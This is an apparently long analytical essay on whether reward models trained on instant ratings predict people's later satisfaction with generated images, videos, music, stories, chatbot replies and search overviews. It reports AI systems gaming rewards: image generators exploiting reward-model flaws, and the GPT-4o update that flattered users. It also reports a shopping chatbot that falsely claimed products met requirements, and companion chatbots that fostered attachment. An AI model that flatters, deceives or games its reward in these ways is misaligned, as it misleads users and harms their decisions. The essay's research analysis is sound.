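Image reward models usually learn from side-by-side choices. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes how researchers collected these choices for two such models, HPSv2 and PickScore. For HPSv2, one annotator chose between two images that different generators had made from the same prompt. For PickScore, people generated images in a web app and chose the one they preferred, or marked a tie. Moderators removed users who chose extremely fast or at random.

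Newer models predict such choices well. *DiT-Reward* (2026) reports 85.6% accuracy on HPDv2, a standard set of human choices between images. That would correspond to a correlation of about 0.9, by the same bell-curve arithmetic that converted a feed model's correlation of 0.2 into 56% of pairs in the right order. The comparison favors the image model, because one of two images from different generators is often plainly worse. Still, the result is good evidence that a model can predict people's reactions to a work nobody has rated, at least their reactions at first glance.

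A reward model's accuracy at predicting instant choices is weak evidence of how well it predicts later ones. Suppose that in 70% of pairs, people would pick the same image after a week of using it as their desktop background as they did at first. A model that matches 85.6% of the instant choices would then match about 64% of the later ones, if its errors were unrelated to people's changes of mind. Even a perfect model of instant choices would match only 70%. Asking people again after a week could raise that limit, which collecting more instant side-by-side choices can't do.

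The choices also reflect the habits of the people who made them. PickScore's data contain a notable number of sexual or otherwise unsafe prompts, despite the moderation. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* warns that training a generator on PickScore may therefore make such images more likely even when the prompt is innocent. A teacher who asks for a picture of a beach could get an image shaped by the preferences of people who wanted something else. A satisfaction survey would have the same problem if the people who answered it used the generator differently from everyone else.

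### When image training goes on too long

The theory of over-optimisation predicts that true quality first rises with the reward, then stalls or falls. Image researchers have seen this repeatedly and usually call it *reward hacking*, meaning that the generator exploits flaws in the reward model.

In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), researchers trained an image generator against one reward model and tracked its PickScore, which was not used in the training. The reward and PickScore rose together at first, but PickScore levelled off or fell with longer training. The reward model tended to give higher scores to images with people in them, so the generator sometimes added people the prompt hadn't asked for. The generator also drifted toward an anime style when the prompt didn't call for realism.

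Ratings of single images can't show that a generator's images all look alike, just as an item-level survey can't show that a feed has become too narrow. A person rating one anime lighthouse might like it very much and notice the problem only on the tenth request, when the lighthouse, the tractor and the bowl of soup all look like stills from the same cartoon.

*Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a more sudden failure in a generator trained against the reward model HPSv2. The generator's score kept rising, but around step 160 image quality began to collapse and colours became severely over-saturated. With UnifiedReward as the reward model, the images instead drifted toward an unnaturally dark style.

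The researchers blame part of this on the training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). It makes a group of images for one prompt, scores them, and converts each score into an *advantage*, which determines how strongly training favours that image:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Here are two invented groups of four lighthouses:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 |
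|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training: score | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| Early in training: advantage | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Later: score | 0.501 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| Later: advantage | 1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |

In the first group, image 1 might be the only one with a properly drawn lighthouse. In the second, all four images are fine and image 1 is very slightly more colourful. Training pushes the generator towards image 1 equally hard in both cases. Once a generator's images score much alike, training can therefore reinforce differences too small for anyone to care about, and doing this for long enough produces garish pictures.

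This would be a serious problem for satisfaction models, whose predictions are weak and probably close together. If most viewers give four or five stars, a model trained on their answers will tend to predict a score between four and five for nearly every work. *Pref-GRPO* replaces each image's score with the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins, and reports much more stable training. A company could ask for similar comparisons in a delayed survey, such as which of two songs from last week someone would rather keep.

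Combining several reward models helps only somewhat. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps with various rewards. When the reward came from the object detector GDino, the GDino score rose steadily while scores for human preference and aesthetic quality fell. Rewards that improved the match between image and prompt also reduced realism and variety. An ensemble of rewards lessened these problems, but each reward's biases remained.

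In most of these experiments, the evidence of failure is that one model's score rose and another's didn't, and the second model could also be wrong. But at least some of the failures are real, because the images visibly contain over-saturated colours and people nobody asked for.

Reward models have improved since HPSv2. *HPSv3* (2025) introduced a successor trained on a wider range of images and reports less reward hacking than with three older models. *HPSv3++* (2026) introduced a version that accounts for how capable the generator is and how far its training has gone, but reports that both this version and HPSv3 became more prone to reward hacking under more aggressive training settings. Better reward models therefore seem to let a company push training further before it goes wrong, but not without limit.

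A generator's faults also depend on the design of the reward model it is trained against. *DiT-Reward* compared its own reward model with HPSv3 after training both on the same preference data. Generators trained against the new model gained more in realism and detail, while those trained against HPSv3 followed prompts slightly better, especially late in training. The researchers suspect the difference comes from what each reward model had learned before preference training. Two companies could therefore collect identical survey answers, train different satisfaction models on them, and end up with generators that have different faults.

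A company could use this by training two satisfaction models of different designs and looking for works on which their predictions differ, since those are the works most worth having people rate.

### Sora's six-month promise

When OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing short AI-generated videos, on September 30, 2025, it promised to judge the app by users' later satisfaction. In his launch post, *Sora 2*, Sam Altman wrote that most users, looking back on the past six months, should feel that their lives were better than they would have been without Sora. If they didn't, the company would make significant changes, and if it couldn't fix the problem, it would discontinue the service.

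According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025), the app would periodically poll users on their wellbeing and offer them the chance to adjust their feed. Altman also mentioned periodic checks on mood and wellbeing. Neither post gives the wording of the questions or the result that would count as failure.

Altman asked people to compare their lives with how they would have been if they had never installed Sora, which a poll about today's mood wouldn't measure. Someone who felt worse in February than in September might blame Sora when the cause was a lost job or a dark winter. OpenAI had an unusually good way to avoid this problem because it launched the app by invitation. It could have chosen at random whom to invite, then asked both the invited and uninvited groups six months later how their lives were going.

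Measuring Sora's effect on wellbeing by inviting one group to use it and comparing their survey answers with another group's would have needed a great many people. The trade publication RCTV's *Sora shutdown what the numbers mean* gives the app's 30-day retention as 1%, citing an investor who cited the analytics firm Sensor Tower. This figure is third-hand, so it is only a rough guide. If 1% of those invited kept using the app, and it raised their wellbeing by 0.2 standard deviations and had no effect on anyone else, the average effect across the invited group would be 0.002 standard deviations. By the formula for statistical power, detecting that effect would take about 3.9 million answers in each group.

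Polling only current users would be much easier, but with retention that low, the poll would miss nearly everyone who had tried the app.

OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) lists views, likes, comments, remixes, requests to see less of something, and details about the user and the creator as ranking signals. Survey answers aren't on the list, although OpenAI presents it as a set of examples. The company also said it wasn't optimising for time spent and that it favoured videos likely to inspire people to make their own. In the scheme Cunningham and colleagues use, the six-month aim was therefore a company goal, while the terms in the value formula were largely engagement signals. Neither launch post describes using wellbeing answers to train the video generator.

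The app didn't last long enough to test the promise. AP (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI was shutting it down. That was six days before the first outside users could have looked back over six months of use. The app closed on April 26, so only people who joined in the first four weeks could have used it for that long.

Altman's explanation, in an interview with the journalist Laurie Segall, was that "it's all about compute" (summarised in iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had considered moving Sora into ChatGPT, but realised that this would create incentives to make decisions it didn't want to make. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Sora cost about a million dollars a day to run and that its number of users fell from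 about a million to about 500,000. The Journal also described worries inside OpenAI that low-quality videos could damage the brand.

The closure therefore isn't evidence that users felt worse off, or that a company can't aim for users' later satisfaction. But Sora's early numbers do show that a first reaction can predict little about later demand. The app topped Apple's App Store chart and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), yet downloads had fallen 45% by January.

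Low retention is still hard to interpret. RCTV attributes it to people using video generators for particular projects rather than to fill spare time. Someone who made a birthday video, was fully satisfied with it and deleted the app would count as a lost user, so the retention figure is weak evidence about the quality of the videos.

### Music: the first hearing and the fiftieth

For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) at Google collected about 300,000 choices between pairs of generated clips from users of MusicLM, an earlier music generator. They trained a reward model on these choices and used it to fine-tune MusicLM. Human raters preferred the fine-tuned version to the original. Raters liked the music even more when the training combined users' choices with automatic scores for sound quality and for how well the music fitted the prompt.

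The researchers also found that sound quality and fit to the prompt explained only part of what people preferred. This matters for a satisfaction model because it suggests that listeners' choices reflect something about music that a checklist of such qualities would miss. But both the listeners and the raters who judged the final system compared clips they had just heard. MusicRL supports the claim that a model can learn people's musical preferences well enough to be used in training. It doesn't show whether people would still prefer the same clips later.

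*SongEval* (2025) collected ratings of 2,399 full songs from 16 annotators with musical training, who judged qualities such as structure, natural phrasing and memorability. Listeners who hear a full song can notice problems such as a second chorus that doesn't develop. But an annotator who rates a song's memorability right after hearing it is predicting whether people will remember it. A company could test that by playing people ten seconds of the song a week later.

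Psychologists have studied how repetition changes people's liking for music by human composers. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, varied how often people heard each piece and whether they listened closely or did something else while it played. After background listening, people gave higher ratings to the pieces they had heard more often. After close listening, their liking for the most realistic music first rose with repetition and then fell.

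So there is decent evidence that a first hearing differs from later ones, as the argument for satisfaction models requires. The same experiment also complicates the design of the survey, because the right time to ask depends on how people listen. Someone who plays a generated piano piece while working may like it more in March than in January, while someone who listens closely may be tired of it by then. If a company pools their answers, the two trends could cancel out, and a satisfaction model would learn that repetition makes no difference.

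The researchers also decided when to repeat each piece, so the experiment kept listeners who had become bored. A survey of people still playing a song would miss those listeners.

### Stories: whole works and short passages

For stories, how much people read may matter as much as how long they have to think about it. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used complete short pieces that people had posted on Reddit in response to writing prompts. It paired stories written for the same prompt and used readers' votes to decide which was better. Reward models trained on about 44,000 pairs matched readers' votes on 78% of the pairs held back for testing, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose language model in the study.

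This is encouraging for the prediction premise because creative writing is about as subjective as any work a company might want to score, and a model trained on human preferences did better than one relying on general knowledge. In another study, the researchers' models also agreed with people about newly generated stories. However, an upvote is an engagement signal rather than a survey answer, and a reader can upvote a story after two good paragraphs without finishing it.

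Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers*, asked people to compare excerpts of up to 450 words that trained writers and AI systems had written in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. When the AI worked from instructions and examples, readers with expert training strongly preferred the human versions, while ordinary readers gave mixed verdicts. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, experts preferred the AI's writing, and ordinary readers' preferences also shifted toward it.

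The disagreement in the first round shows that what readers prefer depends on which readers a company asks. A company that surveyed only ordinary readers about the prompted excerpts would have missed faults that experts saw at once. This is a problem for the premise that people can report a considered judgement, because an untrained reader may never form one about some qualities of prose, however long the company waits.

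Neither design would catch the locked-room murder that the ending fails to explain. A 450-word excerpt has no ending. Reddit stories do, but they take only a few minutes to read, and a novel-length work could have problems that don't arise in such short pieces. A direct comparison would give one group of readers the opening chapters of several generated stories and another group the complete texts, then check whether both groups ranked the stories in the same order. If they did, companies could keep using passages, which cost far less to rate.

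### Flattery and the thumbs-up button

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, that added quick feedback to its training. Users soon complained that the updated model praised almost anything they told it, and the company withdrew the update within days.

The following week, OpenAI explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI acknowledged that user feedback can favour agreeable replies.

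A small change of weights can have this effect. Here are made-up scores for two replies to someone who wants to put their savings into a café that sells only toast:

| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted thumbs-up score | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total with thumbs-up weighted 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| Total with thumbs-up weighted 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The flattering reply wins once the weight on thumbs-up passes 0.5. No score has changed, and the thumbs-up prediction may be perfectly accurate.

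OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the people who tried the new model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers and released the model. An A/B test that measures users' immediate reactions can't reveal a fault in those reactions.

This case supports the premise that instant judgements can mislead, and counts against the premise that a reward stays valid during training. It is weaker evidence than an experiment, because OpenAI changed several things at once and hasn't shown how much the thumbs-up data alone contributed. As a remedy, the company said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction when collecting and using feedback.

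*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes two later experiments that tested flattery more directly, with 1,604 people in all. In one, participants discussed a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot. People who received flattering answers rated them higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. They also became surer that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person.

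The result on willingness to return is bad news for retention as a correction. Ratings and return both favoured the flattering chatbot, so a company that replaced one with the other would have learned the same lesson twice. (The participants said that they would come back, and the researchers didn't wait to see whether they did.)

A delayed survey might not help much either, because time doesn't improve a judgement unless it brings new information. Someone who tells a flattering chatbot about a row with their sister, and then avoids her for a month, may still think the advice was excellent because they never hear her side. A more useful survey question would be whether the two are speaking again.

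### Rating the advice after seeing what it led to

In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, after buyers received new information, their ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback fell sharply, but their ratings of the one trained with hindsight did not.

The researchers also measured how well people chose, which most studies of satisfaction can't do. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. A shopper who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Anyone who bought a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by what they paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable product cost $800 scored 0.8.

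People advised by the chatbot trained on immediate feedback averaged −0.16, worse than if they had bought nothing. Those advised by the other chatbot averaged 0.43. The first chatbot had learned to claim that products met a requirement when they didn't, which pleases shoppers only until they open the product.

For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's immediate ratings no longer had a statistically significant correlation with how well they did (p = 0.47). The correlation was significant for the chatbot trained with hindsight (p = 0.0005). This is over-optimisation with real people as the judges, whereas the image experiments mostly used one model to check another. With about 100 people in each group, the study can't show that the first correlation was exactly zero, but the purchases are strong evidence that the ratings had become a poor guide.

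In the simulations, satisfaction ratings rose steadily as training on immediate feedback went on, while the shoppers' true results fell. The same happened in simulations of restaurant recommendations and advice about choosing courses. On a general test of truthfulness, the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did slightly worse than the model it started from, and the one trained with hindsight did better, even though both had trained only on shopping conversations.

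Hindsight training is the best evidence here that a later judgement can make a better reward. Its main limitation is that none of the feedback used in training came from people. They only judged the finished chatbots, in ten shopping scenarios with replies written in advance. The method also relied on product facts that a system could simulate, which a ballad doesn't have.

Generated works sometimes have outcomes that can be checked. A company could learn whether a printer rejected a poster because the text was illegible, or whether a five-year-old asked for the bedtime story again. Such feedback would be closer to the shopping study than a general question about satisfaction.

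### Wanting more while liking it less

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure of having something, from *wanting*, the pull toward getting it. Surveys and retention are both supposed to capture the two, but repeated use can separate them. In *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied both in trials with 3,532 people, some of whom used a chatbot regularly for a month. They adjusted the model's internal workings to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user, then randomly assigned people to different versions.

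With repeated use, people enjoyed the chatbot less, but signs of attachment and their intention to seek companionship from AI in future both grew. A month of extensive use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

This is close to the worst case for a company that trains on retention. People felt a stronger pull to return even as they enjoyed their visits less, so a rising return rate would have looked like success. The two-system model of feeds predicts a similar gap between pull and enjoyment within a single session, but here the gap developed over weeks, and the next item starting automatically could not have kept people going.

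A survey would have worked better if the company had asked the same people more than once, because a single rating in the first week would have measured the chatbot's appeal when it was highest.

How far this applies to images, songs and stories probably depends on whether the work offers company. A picture of a lighthouse doesn't, but a story app with a recurring character who remembers the reader's name might well do so, and training a generator on return visits would favor more characters like that.

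### Predicting satisfaction with AI overviews

Search engines now show *AI overviews*, generated summaries above the ordinary results. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict how satisfied people were with these summaries. This study is the closest match to a satisfaction model for generated works, because its labels are survey answers from the people who received the text.

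An unnamed search company put a five-point question under its overviews, and the researchers used answers about 6,589 searches by some 5,400 people. Their system, STaRS, is a language model that reads the search, the overview and a record of what the person did next. It judges what each action implies about satisfaction, then predicts the rating. The researchers compared it with many other methods on 1,318 searches that had played no part in training:

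| Method | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Automatic score for faithfulness to sources | 0.04 |
| Rule based mainly on reading time | 0.29 |
| Best automatic score for relevance | 0.32 |
| Best method using only the search and the overview | 0.37 |
| Best older type of model using behaviour | 0.41 |
| STaRS | 0.46 |

Even STaRS was off by an average of more than one point on the five-point scale. But 0.46 is much better than the 0.2 that one platform reported for its feed, so the result gives some support to the prediction premise.

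The near-zero figure for faithfulness suggests that an overview can misreport its sources and still satisfy its reader, much as hearts were no guide to whether replies from Meta's chatbot were true. But the figure doesn't prove that people don't care about faithfulness. The automatic score may measure it poorly, or there may have been too few unfaithful overviews to affect the figure.

Behaviour helped, though it was harder to interpret than in ordinary search, where clicking a result and reading it for more than thirty seconds normally counts in the page's favour. Under an AI overview, the same behaviour may mean that the overview left out what the person needed, or that it made them curious. STaRS uses the content of the page to decide between these explanations, which probably accounts for part of its lead over a fixed rule about reading time.

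A generator needs its reward before there is any user behaviour to observe, so a reward model can use only the search and the text. The relevant correlation is therefore closer to 0.37 than to 0.46. The 0.37 may be a little low, because Wang and colleagues hadn't trained the text-only methods on people's ratings. In a fairer comparison, where they ran their own method without that training, removing behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35.

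A company could still use behaviour indirectly by having a system like STaRS estimate satisfaction for the millions of searches where nobody answered the question, then training a text-only reward model on those estimates. Google's satisfaction imputation network fills in missing answers for a feed in roughly this way. The risk is that the reward model would learn from errors in the estimates.

The researchers measured their correlations across different searches, but a generator has to choose between answers to the same search. The correlation of 0.37 therefore doesn't show how much satisfaction would rise from picking the best of 100 overviews. The calculation that gave 0.5 for a correlation of 0.2 gives a gain of about 0.93 standard deviations here, but only if the correlation is just as high among answers to the same search. Suppose half of all searches are for simple facts and get an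 average rating of 4, while the other half are for medical advice and get an average of 2, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. A model that scored overviews only by the type of search would have a correlation of about 0.71 with people's ratings. But it would give all 100 candidate overviews for a search the same score, so using it to choose between them would not raise satisfaction.

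Wang and colleagues leave the use of predicted satisfaction as a training reward to future work. Before trying it, a search company could randomly show people one of two overviews for the same common search, collect ratings of both, and check how often the model predicts higher satisfaction for the one that people rated higher.
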